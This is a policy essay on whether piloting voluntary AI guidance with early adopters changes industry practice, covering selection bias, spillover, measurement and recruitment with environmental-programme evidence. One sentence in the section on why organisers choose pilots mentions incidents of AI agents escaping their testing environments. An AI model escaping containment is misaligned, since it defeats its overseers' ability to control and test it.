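# Whether piloting voluntary AI guidance with early adopters changes industry practice

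## What a pilot of voluntary AI guidance is and how it is meant to work

Voluntary AI guidance is advice on developing or using artificial intelligence that no law requires companies to follow. Governments, regulators and international bodies write it. A recent example is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It lays out six steps for finding, reducing and reporting the harm that a company's AI systems may do.

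A pilot is a trial of guidance with a limited group of organisations for a set period, before or just after its general release. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring voluntary guidance, so the bodies that issue it often start with a few willing companies and hope the rest of the industry will follow.

In *Trying It Out*, a review of government pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for rigorous evaluations that take place while the policy can still change. By that standard, a trial that starts once the final text is out is not a pilot. Organisers use the word for both, and the wider definition follows their usage, but the difference matters because companies' experience can only improve a text that is still open to change. Jowell also advised against labels such as "trailblazer" and "pathfinder", because they raise expectations of success and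 make neutral evaluation harder. The label "early adopter programme" arguably has the same effects.

### Early adopters

An early adopter is an organisation that takes up guidance well before most of its industry, whether or not it joined a pilot. The term comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) drew on some 500 studies of how new ideas and techniques spread, including one of Iowa farmers taking up hybrid seed corn.

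Rogers sorted adopters by when they adopted. If the adoption dates form a bell curve, the early adopters are the people who adopt between one and two standard deviations before the average date, about 13.5% of the population. A small group of "innovators" comes before them, and the early majority, the late majority and the "laggards" come after. The diffusion scholar James Dearing gave the same figure in a talk summarised in *Translating research into practice*, the proceedings of a 2020 retreat for rheumatology researchers. The figure follows from the shape of the bell curve and where Rogers chose to cut it, so it gives an organiser no reason to expect that 13.5% of an industry will volunteer.

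The label "early adopter" also applies only in hindsight, because a company that volunteers to try guidance is early only if others adopt it later. Using the label at the start of a pilot assumes that they will, which is the result the organiser hopes for.

Organisers care about early adopters because they are thought to influence others. *Adoption and diffusion of zoning bylaws banning fast food drive-through services*, a study of Canadian municipalities, summarises Rogers's theory that early adopters are "respectable" and that later adopters often seek their opinion before deciding. Dearing makes a slightly narrower claim, that only some early adopters act as models for others and that these need not be vocal advocates.

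### Three formats

Pilots of AI guidance come in three main formats, which differ in what the company does and what the organiser gets out of it.

| Format | What the company does | What the organiser gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing a draft text | Applies the draft to its own systems and reports what was unclear, impossible or missing | Corrections, while the text can still change |
| Publishing case studies | Uses the guidance and lets the organiser publish an account of how | Worked examples to show to other companies |
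| Testing a product in a sandbox | Tries out a product under a regulator's supervision | Early knowledge of a new product and of how the rules fit it |

The European Union tried the first format in 2019 with a draft checklist for trustworthy AI. The public self-report is similar to the case study. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 31 such self-reports between June and September 2026 under the Hiroshima framework, a voluntary scheme that the OECD developed at the G7's request.

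A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets selected companies test a product under supervision, with advice and sometimes relief from rules. The idea comes from finance. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), set out the plan for the first one in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015). A start-up without a licence could get a restricted authorisation that covered only the test. A firm that already had a licence could get individual guidance on how the rules applied to its test, a waiver of particular rules, or a letter promising that the FCA would take no enforcement action over the test if the firm kept to the agreed conditions.

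The FCA's example was software that gives automatic financial advice. A firm would offer it to a limited number of customers, and human advisers would check each piece of advice before any money moved. The firm learns how customers use the software and how its algorithm compares with human judgement. The FCA can have consumer protections built in before the product reaches a mass market. It later published what it learned from the first year in its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*.

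More than 50 countries had set up sandboxes by 2020, according to *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. This shows that regulators copy one another, but not that companies do. The EU's AI Act now requires every member state to establish at least one AI sandbox, as *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) explains.

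A sandbox tests a product rather than guidance, and the rules that apply are usually binding. It still belongs with the other two formats because companies choose to enter, they receive advice that goes beyond the text of the law, and the organiser hopes the lessons will be useful beyond the participants.

None of the three formats includes a comparison group by default. Jowell distinguishes impact pilots, which measure a policy's effects against a comparison such as a control group, from process pilots, which explore how best to put a policy into practice. AI pilots in these formats are process pilots unless someone adds a comparison. They can show whether a company can use the guidance, but not whether it would have done the same without it.

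Organisers do not always decide which of these they want. In the Policy Innovation Research Unit's *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013), a report of a London seminar, the health policy researcher Stefanie Ettelt described three English health pilots that had four purposes between them: to experiment, to start implementing early, to demonstrate the policy to others, and to learn how to operate it. The purposes shifted while the pilots were running. One pilot began as early implementation and rather suddenly became an unplanned, rigorous measurement of outcomes.

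### Why organisers choose pilots over immediate rules

The most common reason for running a pilot is uncertainty. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* describes the Collingridge dilemma, in which rules on a technology are easiest to accept early, when its effects are hard to know, and hardest to accept later, when the evidence is available. A pilot is an attempt to get some of that evidence early.

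Companies also know things that regulators do not, such as what their systems do, where the tests fail, and which recommendations an engineer could follow in day-to-day work. Without this knowledge, an organiser may write rules that nobody can apply. A trial with companies is one of the cheaper ways to gain it.

The OECD can make recommendations, but it has no authority to fine a company. A national regulator does, but its powers are weaker abroad, and AI products cross borders easily. Even the FCA could not waive every requirement in 2015, because EU law, which then applied in the UK, fixed many of them.

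Participants in the London seminar also mentioned less flattering reasons. Professional groups are less likely to object to a proposal presented as a pilot. A pilot can also postpone a controversial question for a few years, which British officials call "kicking it into the long grass".

*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) was written after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments. It describes policymakers as having to choose between acting on limited information and waiting for conclusive data that may arrive too late to prevent harm. A pilot only partly avoids this choice. If it takes a year to run and another to write up, policymakers are still mostly waiting, and the systems it studied may be out of date by the end. Voluntary commitments are also easy to drop. The OECD gives the example of the social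 network X, which left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023.

### The argument in four links

The case for piloting voluntary guidance, as a way to change an industry, has four links:

1. The pilot improves the guidance.
2. Participants change their practice.
3. Other companies follow.
4. The results shape standards or law.

There is some reason to believe in each. Trials improve texts. When the UK government tried out a pack of documents for house sellers on 159 private homes, the organisers used early results to refine the pack during the trial, and found that the report on the property's condition needed changes. Participants also get help and attention they would otherwise lack, which might well change what they do.

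Organisers expect other companies to follow early adopters because of reputation and example. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, a post on the OECD's AI blog, argues that companies which address risks openly gain the trust of investors, customers and regulators, and with it a competitive edge. If that is right, competitors have a reason to copy them. But this is the organiser's own argument, and the post offers no figures to support it. Rogers's work suggests a further difficulty, which is that people adopt new things more readily when they can see others benefit from them. An Iowa farmer could see a neighbour's corn, but a company can't see a competitor's internal risk review. Case studies are an attempt to make the benefits of such reviews visible.

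*MARLA* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act treats sandboxes as a means of regulatory learning, so the results can, at least in principle, inform standards and law.

A pilot can succeed at any one step and still fail at the next. Suppose a company called Larkfield, which sells software that ranks job applicants, joins a pilot of draft guidance that recommends a full bias test before every release. Larkfield updates its software weekly and tells the organiser that no company could test so often. The organiser changes the guidance to recommend a full test whenever the training data change. The guidance is now better, but perhaps only Larkfield's policy officer ever reads it, the engineers carry on as before, and the organiser still puts the company's logo on its website. This is symbolic adoption, which means signing or reporting without changing what the company does.

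Suppose instead that the engineers start testing and catch a fault that pushed applicants with career breaks down the list. Practice at Larkfield has changed, but its competitors can read the case study and still do nothing, because testing costs money and the employers who buy the software never ask about it.

Or employers may start to ask and competitors may follow, but the committee writing the technical standard may have closed its text months ago, and the parliament drafting a law on hiring software may never hear of the pilot. This happens even to pilots with far better connections. One evaluator at the London seminar recalled that the leaders of a government department had settled the policy before the evaluators finished their report, apparently without referring to their work.

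The later links do not always depend on the earlier ones, however. A parliament could copy the rewritten line about training data into law even if Larkfield changed nothing and no competitor took notice. Every seller of such software would then have to test, and the pilot would have changed the industry through the text alone.

### The main doubt and the main defence

The main doubt about these pilots is that the volunteers were already doing the work. Larkfield may have joined because it had tested for bias for years and was happy to be seen doing it. This pre-existing difference between volunteers and other companies is called selection. The effect on participants is the change in their practice that would not have happened without the pilot. If eight in ten participants tested for bias before the pilot and nine in ten do so afterwards, the pilot accounts for at most one participant in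 ten, even if far fewer companies in the rest of the industry test for bias.

Rogers's theory gives good grounds for this doubt. The early adopters it describes have more money, education and standing than later adopters, which is part of why others listen to them. But these advantages also make them a poor guide to what others can do. A firm with a legal department and a risk team can work through long guidance in a way that a firm of 20 people cannot. Some schemes deliberately choose firms that are already prepared. To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm had to show that it had already put resources into understanding the regulations and reducing the risks.

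Even if a pilot changes practice among its participants, the change may not spread to companies that did not take part. Dearing advises knowing the denominator, which is the total number of potential adopters. Thirty enthusiastic companies could be most of a small industry but only a tiny share of a large one.

The main defence of such a pilot is that it can succeed without changing industry practice, by improving the guidance or informing a later law. Jowell held that a pilot which exposes a flawed policy counts as a success, since it may have spared the government a larger failure. One of his cases was Earnings Top-Up, a British trial of an earnings supplement that never went nationwide. The government changed during the trial and the new ministers preferred other measures, but the trial helped to improve the design of later policies. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New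 Zealand, summarises a framework by the scholars Marsh and McConnell that separates process, programme and political success. Process success concerns how a policy is made, and programme success concerns the policy itself. A pilot can have one of the three kinds of success without the others.

The defence is sound as far as it goes, but almost any pilot produces some feedback, so an organiser whose participants changed nothing can always say afterwards that the aim was to learn. The defence therefore needs evidence that the organiser did learn something, such as a passage rewritten because of what a company reported, or a clause in a law that can be traced to the trial. The organiser also needs to have stated the aim beforehand. Jowell's rule was that organisers must make the precise purpose of a pilot explicit in advance, whether that is to measure impact, to test delivery, or both.

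## Deciding beforehand what would count as changed practice

Before the pilot starts, an organiser that hopes to change an industry needs to decide which practice should change, in which companies, by how much and by when. It cannot go back later and measure what companies did before they joined, and if it chooses among several figures afterwards, it will be tempted to pick the one that rose.

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed 418 people responsible for AI at Australian organisations. The share of organisations in its top category rose from 8% to 12% in a year, while the average score fell by one point, to 43 out of 100. Without a measure chosen beforehand, a government could quote the top category as evidence of progress, and a critic could respond with the average. Fifth Quadrant also revised the index that year to match a national standard, so a one-point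 change means little.

### The steps of uptake

Using guidance can mean anything from signing it to harming fewer people. The table shows five steps of uptake, with examples from Larkfield, the fictional seller of software that ranks job applicants.

| Step | Example | Usable indicator | How the indicator misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signing | Larkfield endorses guidance on bias testing | Share of companies that have signed | Signing costs almost nothing, and the promise may not cover products already on sale |
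| Publishing a document | It posts a bias-testing policy on its website | Share of companies with a public policy on the practice | A policy may describe only an intention, while a company that tests in private counts as doing nothing |
| Putting a procedure in place | It requires a bias test when the training data change | Share of such releases with a dated test record | Staff may run the test after deciding to release, or ignore the result |
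| Changing a decision | It holds back an update that failed the test | Share of failed tests that led to a fix, delay or withdrawal | A company can set the pass mark so low that hardly anything fails |
| Changing an outcome | Applicants with career breaks no longer rank below equally qualified applicants | Difference in average rank between the two groups | The difference can shrink because other people applied, or because an employer changed the job description |

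Companies do not have to take these steps in order. Larkfield could test its software for years without signing anything, and a count of signatures would not include the company.

The voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House from 2023 show a gap between signing and doing. They included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 signatories on evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Counting signatures would have given 100%, but the average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

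The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. This is weaker evidence of bad security than it looks, because a company may have good reasons not to publish how it guards its weights, and Wang and colleagues point out that some of the signatories mostly do not develop models. Companies could also keep the commitments while doing little. The text that the first seven signed covered only models more powerful than any then released, so it did not apply to the products they were already selling.

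The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to clear this up. Such reports would help, but they would still need to be compared with a record of what each company did before signing.

Procedures are harder to count than documents because people overrate their own procedures. In Fifth Quadrant's survey, 58% of respondents were highly confident about human control of their AI systems, but only 23% had put specific oversight measures in place. The most common practice, at 49%, was fully documenting how the organisation developed its AI. Only 25% had clearly designated who was responsible for AI.

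Fifth Quadrant's later article *Most Australian AI has no safety net* covers nearly 250 organisations that chose to assess themselves with an online version of the index. Of these, 45% reported having a committee for AI risk or governance, but only 20% reported robust processes to detect unintended consequences, new risks or drift (a gradual change in how well a model works) once a system was live. An organiser who counted committees would find more than twice as much uptake as one who counted working checks. Dated test records are better evidence than these self-reports, and an organiser can ask to see a few.

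It can be unclear whether a rise or a fall in a measure of decisions or outcomes is an improvement. *Evaluating the Social Effects of Environmental Leadership Programs* (Borck, Coglianese and Nash, 2008) discusses American schemes that reward companies for going beyond environmental law. One of its examples is the number of complaints residents make about a factory. Fewer complaints may mean better relations, but so may more complaints, if residents have only just started talking to the company. Reports of AI incidents have the same problem, since a company that begins to monitor its systems will find more faults. Borck and colleagues advise collecting several indicators for each goal. Writing down beforehand which direction counts as improvement would also help.

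For a pilot that lasts about a year, the best main measure is probably a procedure that leaves a record, such as a bias test dated before the release. Signing the guidance takes too little effort to mean much, and outcomes depend on a lot besides the guidance. The organiser can then examine a few decisions closely to see whether the tests affected them.

### Counting every company, and counting again later

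Because the organiser set out to change the industry, uptake should be measured across all its companies, not just the participants. Suppose 20 companies in an industry of 1,000 join the pilot, and 18 of them use the practice, as do 147 of the other 980. The organiser could truthfully report 90% uptake among participants, but uptake across the industry would be 16.5%.

Public health researchers have a similar problem with programmes that work well in carefully chosen groups but disappoint elsewhere. Many use a framework called RE-AIM (reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance), under which a programme can score well on effectiveness and badly on adoption. *Test@work*, an evaluation of HIV testing for construction workers, explains that the adoption part examines whether the organisations that take part resemble those that do not.

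The organiser should draw up the list of companies before recruiting anyone, and keep companies on it even if they later close or refuse to answer. Borck and colleagues warn that companies outside a scheme have less reason to fill in its survey. If those that do answer already care about bias, the survey will overstate uptake among companies outside the scheme.

A matching average is weak evidence that the companies that answered represent all companies. The organisations that used Fifth Quadrant's online tool averaged 44 out of 100, against 43 in the earlier survey, and the firm takes this as a sign that 44 is a fair estimate for the whole country. But the online group had larger shares at both extremes, with 31% in the lowest category, against 17% in the survey, and 21% in the highest, against 12%.

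The organiser can weight companies by sales or by users rather than counting each one equally. If the 20 participants sell 60% of the industry's software, a simple count of companies understates how many job applicants the pilot could affect. The organiser should choose the weights before seeing which ones make the pilot look more successful.

Firms may also drop a practice once the pilot ends. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to Indian weaving firms nine years after a randomised experiment had changed how some of them managed their plants. Those plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Managers leaving and directors having too little time were among the most common reasons. The plants were still well ahead of the comparison group, so the experiment had a lasting effect, but a measurement taken when it ended would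 have overstated that effect. Few of the practices had spread to other firms in the study, although many had spread within firms.

Another reason to measure a pilot's effects late is that people may behave differently because they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Borck and colleagues think any voluntary scheme is open to this effect, which should fade once the organiser stops watching. The RE-AIM term for what remains is maintenance, which *Exploring the Integration of Consumer Activity Trackers*, a study of a weight-management programme, defines as how far a programme becomes embedded in routine practice.

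In AI, a late measurement has to cover new products, because Larkfield may keep testing the model it brought to the pilot but never test its replacement.

### Two formulas and a worked example

Let p be the participants' share of the industry, selection their head start over the other companies, and spread the change that the pilot causes in those other companies. Then:

Industry change = p × effect on participants + (1 − p) × spread

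Gap between participants and others afterwards = selection + effect on participants − spread

The industry change is the average of the two groups' changes, weighted by group size. The gap is the participants' final level minus the others' final level. Participants finish at their starting level, plus whatever they would have gained anyway, plus the pilot's effect on them. The others finish at their own starting level, plus what they would have gained anyway, plus spread. If both groups would have gained the same amount anyway, that amount cancels out.

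Take an invented industry of 1,000 companies, of which 20 join a pilot. The organiser also measures a similar industry that had no pilot.

| Group | Using the practice before | Using it after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 participants | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) | +20 points |
| 980 other companies | 98 (10%) | 147 (15%) | +5 points |
| Similar industry without a pilot | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

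The similar industry suggests that uptake would have risen by 3 percentage points anyway. This gives:

- Effect on participants: 20 − 3 = 17 points
- Spread: 5 − 3 = 2 points
- Industry change: 0.02 × 17 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.3 points
- Final gap: 90 − 15 = 75 points, made up of 60 of selection, plus 17, minus 2

The industry change amounts to 23 companies, only three or four of which are participants. The spread to other companies accounts for the rest because, although it is only 2 points compared with an effect of 17 on participants, it applies to 49 times as many companies. Without any spread, the pilot would have changed the industry by about a third of a point.

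Sixty of the 75 points in the gap were there before the pilot began. The full gap would look best in a press release, but it is nearly useless as evidence that the pilot changed practice.

Vaccine researchers make similar calculations, because vaccinating some people can protect others. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* presents definitions by Hudgens and Halloran that match the ones here fairly closely. The indirect effect on unvaccinated people corresponds to spread, and the overall effect on a typical person, vaccinated or not, corresponds to industry change.

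Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, make the same distinction between the impact of participating in a scheme and the impact of the scheme itself. They applied it to 33/50, an American programme to reduce releases of toxic chemicals, and found that ignoring spillovers can significantly underestimate the programme's effect.

### When spread hides the effect

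A common way to remove selection bias is to compare changes instead of final levels. Borck and colleagues recommend this method, called difference-in-differences. The investigator measures participants and non-participants before and after the programme, then subtracts the non-participants' change from the participants' change. This requires four sets of data, and an organiser who surveys only the participants, and only at the end, has just one.

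In the worked example, the method gives 20 − 5 = 15 points. This removes the selection bias but understates the true effect on participants by 2 points, because the method assumes the other companies would have made all their gains without the pilot. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) proves that, in general, the method estimates the effect on the treated group minus the spillover onto the untreated group, so greater spillover lowers the estimate.

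Choosing participants by lot would remove selection bias, but companies that lost the draw could still copy those that won. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows how such spillovers can push the measured difference between the two groups towards zero.

*Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2007) argues that a voluntary environmental programme can succeed even if participants end up looking no different from other companies. The programme can spread cost-effective ways of reducing pollution, as long as the information is not competitively sensitive. Once other companies have the information too, it may be impossible to detect any difference between them and the participants. Lyon and Maxwell were responding to a growing number of studies which found that such programmes often had little impact on participants, which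 seemed a natural reason to close them.

The arithmetic is right, but a useless programme could also produce a zero gap between participants and others. Suppose both groups start level and gain 20 points. If a similar industry without a programme gained 3 points, the programme may have added 17 points to both groups. If the similar industry also gained 20, the programme probably added nothing. A zero gap therefore doesn't prove that the programme failed, but an organiser cannot use it as evidence of success.

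Besides using a comparison industry, an organiser who suspects hidden spread can track the gap between participants and other companies over time. Lyon and Maxwell expect this gap to vanish after the early phases, which implies that it may be visible during them. A gap that opens and then closes as the others catch up would fit their account much better than one that never opens. However, if the organiser publishes the guidance on the first day, the gap may never open even in a successful pilot. The organiser can also check whether practice changed more among companies that had more contact with the pilot, such as participants' suppliers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since those companies may have been the keenest to begin with.

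The condition about sensitive information also matters for AI. A method for testing hiring software might spread fairly freely between competitors, but details of how a company protects its model weights probably would not, so a claim that they had spread unnoticed would need much stronger evidence.

### What the comparison industry has to be like

The result of the worked example depends heavily on the assumption that, without the pilot, uptake would have risen by 3 points, as it did in the similar industry. If it would have risen by 5 points, there was no spread and the industry change was 0.3 points. If it would have risen by 1 point, spread was 4 points and the industry change was 4.3 points.

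For software that ranks job applicants, a reasonable comparison might be software that scores prospective tenants, which uses similar technology and raises similar worries about bias but has different customers. The comparison works only if uptake in the two industries would have risen by the same amount without the pilot. Nobody can observe that directly, but several years of earlier figures would show whether uptake had been changing by similar amounts in both.

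The assumption is less likely to hold for the participants than for everyone else. They started at 70%, and some may have joined because they already planned to start testing. It would be fairer to compare them with companies in the other industry that also started ahead.

The pilot must also not affect the comparison industry. Vaccine researchers often make a similar assumption, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference: one person's vaccination can affect others in the same group, but not people in another group. This assumption is doubtful for AI guidance, because anyone can read it online and the same consultants may advise both industries. Any spillover makes the pilot look less effective than it was. If the pilot caused 1 of the comparison industry's 3 points, the true spread was 3 points, not 2.

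Other events can spoil the comparison too. A new law on hiring software, or a scandal about one product, would change one industry and not the other. The organiser also has to ask both industries the same questions at the same times, or a change in wording may look like a change in practice.

### How many companies it takes

Even with a perfect comparison industry, 2 points is a very small difference to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of companies needed in each group is 16 × m × (1 − m) / d², where m is the average share of companies using the practice and d is the difference to detect. It gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the example, 15% of the non-participants use the practice after the pilot, against 13% in the comparison industry, so m is 0.14 and d is 0.02:

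16 × 0.14 × 0.86 / 0.02² ≈ 4,800 companies in each group

The industry has only 980 non-participants. With 980 companies in each group, the smallest difference the organiser could reliably detect is about 4.4 points, more than twice the spread in the example.

The rule also assumes that the two groups started at the same level, and it compares them only once, at the end. Comparing changes between two separate rounds of random samples requires about twice as many companies in each round, although following the same companies over time can reduce that number. A larger sample also doesn't correct for a scandal or a law that affects a whole industry. Using several comparison industries would help more with that.

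The effect on participants is much larger, but there are only 20 of them. By the same rule, detecting a 17-point difference would take more than 80 companies in each group. In a group of 20, one company that misreports its practice moves the result by 5 points.

An organiser can work all this out before launch. If it has 20 volunteers and no prospect of recruiting others, it may learn more by finding out who proposed the change, and when, at each company that took up the practice during the pilot. If Larkfield's engineers had scheduled their bias tests before the invitation arrived, the pilot did not cause the tests.

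## Recruiting participants and allowing for who volunteers

How much a pilot can change companies' practice depends partly on why they join. A company that wants to learn how to test for bias has more left to change than one that wants credit for tests it already runs.

Most research on why companies volunteer is about American environmental programmes. These were usually larger and longer than an AI pilot, but companies also joined by choice and often faced no penalty for doing little.

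### Why companies volunteer

A company that behaves well may struggle to prove it, because outsiders can't see what it does and have little reason to trust its own announcements. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, argue that the name of a respected programme helps with this. Only members can use the name, and one member's use doesn't prevent another's, which makes it what economists call a club good. In return, members mainly have to meet the programme's requirements.

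Companies may want this reputation among regulators and activists more than among customers. Innes and Sam (2008) studied 33/50, the programme on toxic chemicals, and found evidence that companies acted because of enforcement and to deter boycotts and regulation, but no sign that they did it for "green marketing".

Free advice attracts companies too. WasteWise, a waste-reduction scheme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), was free to join and offered free technical help, awards and published case studies. Members were supposed to report their results every year, but only about a fifth did so in 1999. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, surveyed members to find out what distinguished those that reported. Members were more likely to report if they had joined to learn about waste reduction and improve their relations with the EPA, or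 if their chief executive supported the scheme. They were less likely to report if they had joined because it was free.

Only 106 of the 947 members replied to the survey, and 64 of those were reporting their results, so conscientious members were heavily overrepresented. The finding still suggests asking on the application form why the company wants to join and who approved the application. The second question is probably more useful, since companies will quickly learn the right answer to the first.

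Finally, a company that has already done the work can join with little extra effort. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) ask whether such programmes might simply let companies benefit from reductions they already expected to make. STAP's *Environmental Certification and the GEF* (2020), advice to an international environmental fund, warns that the fund's project designs typically ignored this kind of selection, although such selection had limited the impact of many voluntary programmes.

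### Which companies stay away

Small companies often lack the staff to take part in a voluntary pilot. *Calling All Volunteers*, a review of research on environmental self-regulation, lists dedicated managers among the factors that encourage companies to take part, and a small firm may have none.

Others may fear that the organiser will tighten the programme's standards after they have spent money on joining, when leaving is expensive, a risk that Potoski and Prakash point out. An AI company might also worry that a voluntary test will become a legal duty, or that the regulator will learn about a fault.

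Shareholders may not be pleased either. *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth* found that companies' share prices fell relative to their expected level when the companies announced that they had joined the EPA's Climate Leaders programme.

The worst performers sometimes volunteer too. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) summarises conflicting evidence. Some studies found that companies that had already cut pollution were more likely to join, while others found that dirtier companies were, which had more need of a better reputation.

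### Early and late joiners of the Climate Challenge

Delmas and Montes-Sancho's study compares companies that joined the Climate Challenge at the start with companies that joined later. The programme, which ran from 1995 to 2000, was an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The government was considering tradable emissions limits at the time, and the industry wanted to show that such limits were unnecessary. The department also suggested that companies might get credit for their reductions if limits came later.

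The study covers 132 large electricity companies. Of these, 62 joined at an official ceremony in March 1995, after more than a year of negotiations over the rules, and 21 joined between late 1995 and the end of 1998. The other 49 did not join.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho wanted to separate the effect of joining from the characteristics that made a company join. They first estimated how likely each company was to join early, join late or stay out, using facts such as how its state's members of Congress voted on the environment, whether it belonged to the trade association, and how much it had invested in air pollution controls. They then tested whether these probabilities predicted carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

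The early joiners were under more political pressure, were more visible, were more likely to belong to the trade association, and had invested more in pollution controls. The late joiners had invested even less than the companies that stayed out. Early joiners then reduced their emissions significantly more than non-participants did, while late joiners did not. Participants as a whole reduced their emissions no more than non-participants did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners tended to cooperate substantively and late joiners only symbolically.

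The size of the effect is unclear. The reported relative reduction is 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants, but in the worked example an early joiner goes from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a fall of about 70%. The direction of the result is safer to rely on than either figure for early joiners.

What caused the cuts is also uncertain. If political pressure made companies both join early and cut emissions, the method could count cuts caused by that pressure as effects of the programme. Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, warns that two-stage models like this one may instead hide a programme's effect by controlling for the things that make it work.

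Still, the study found that early joiners, who had already done more before joining, went on to do more afterwards. This is evidence against the simplest doubt about volunteers, which is that companies with a head start will do nothing more.

It is less encouraging about spread. By October 1996 the department had announced that participants' commitments came to almost half the cuts the United States had pledged, so a company joining after that could reasonably think its contribution was not needed. But staying out could be embarrassing. A campaign group listed Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters partly because it had not joined. A company could easily avoid this by joining and doing nothing. Delmas and Montes-Sancho warn that the EPA's usual approach of starting with well-known companies, in the hope that others will follow, may attract followers who cooperate only symbolically.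 An organiser of an AI pilot who sees signatures rise afterwards should check what the new signatories do before concluding that the practice has spread.

WasteWise seems to show the same pattern, since members that joined in 1999 were less likely to report than those that joined in 1994. But Delmas and Keller began their survey in December 1999, so some of the newest members may not yet have had a year's results to report.

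### Why non-participants sometimes do better

In a 2008 article, Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms. According to *Study*, an account of their work in the trade magazine Environmental Protection, non-participants performed 7.7% better than participants, and 24% better in programmes where companies monitored themselves. Performance meant a measured change in pollution or in something that affects it, such as recycling.

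This is good evidence that membership is a poor sign of improvement, but much weaker evidence that joining made companies worse. Companies with bad records may have joined to repair their reputations, and companies that had already made the cheap cuts may have had less left to cut. If the programme's benefits spread to non-participants, that could have narrowed the gap, as Lyon and Maxwell argue, but it would not by itself put non-participants ahead unless they gained more from the programme than its members did.

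Pooling studies reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't remove a bias that the studies share, and it can hide large differences between programmes. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list five studies that found such programmes quite effective, several that found no benefit, and two that found worse outcomes among participants.

Some of this variation seems to come from how organisers run the programmes. Darnall blames weak goals and the lack of outside checks, which let companies take the credit without doing the work. A larger analysis by Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, supports her on rigour. It combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that whether participants' environmental performance improved depended on how rigorously the programme was governed.

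Selection and a real effect can also occur together. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* examined thousands of American factories and ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires independent verification. The standard attracted companies that already performed better, and they improved further after adopting it.

Darnall adds that voluntary programmes can try out policy ideas before a government applies them to everyone. The 7.7% figure is irrelevant to how well the programmes do this.

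### Two opposite biases

Even a correct estimate of the effect on participants may be wrong for other companies. A pilot would understate the effect elsewhere if its volunteers had little left to improve, and overstate it if they responded more than other companies would.

Both can happen in the same pilot. In the earlier worked example, 14 of the 20 participants used the practice beforehand and 18 did afterwards, a rise of 20 percentage points. The same rise among the other companies, which started at 10%, would take them to 30%. But only six participants were not already using the practice, and four of them adopted it. If two thirds of the other companies without the practice also adopted it, 70% of the other companies would be using it. The pilot's results could therefore support a forecast of either 30% or 70%, and even 30% may be too high if the volunteers were unusually keen.

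Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested how well a programme's early sites predict later ones. Opower, an American company, worked with electricity suppliers to send households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave tips on saving energy. The 58 suppliers ran the programme as 111 randomised trials, involving 8.6 million households. Allcott used the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, to predict the results at the next 101.

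The letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites, but by an average of 1.26% at the later ones. Even after adjusting for differences between the households, one standard method overpredicted the later savings by 0.41 percentage points. Another overpredicted them by 0.66, mainly because more of the later homes had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings at the early sites.

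Each of these trials had a proper control group, so the early results were sound for the places that produced them, but those places were not representative. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more. For-profit suppliers tended to wait for early results and then got smaller savings. Suppliers also often started with households that used a lot of electricity and so had more to save.

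Hardly anyone planned which suppliers would take part. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers, starting with people they knew, and went ahead with those that agreed. Many regulators probably recruit for pilots similarly.

However, the bias may not run in the same direction for AI. Opower's early households had more room to improve, whereas companies that have tested for bias for years have less. Allcott notes that innovative organisations may already run many effective programmes, so a new one adds little. An organiser can at least report results separately for participants that already used the practice at the start and those that did not, and recruit enough of the second group to learn something from them.

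### Choosing how to recruit

How the organiser recruits participants affects who takes part and what the results can show. Several methods can be combined, such as an open call with a lottery.

| Choice | Main cost | What it lets the organiser conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open call | Attracts companies that already follow the subject | How keen companies use the guidance |
| Invitation | Takes time and may look like favouritism | How the invited kinds of company use it, if most accept |
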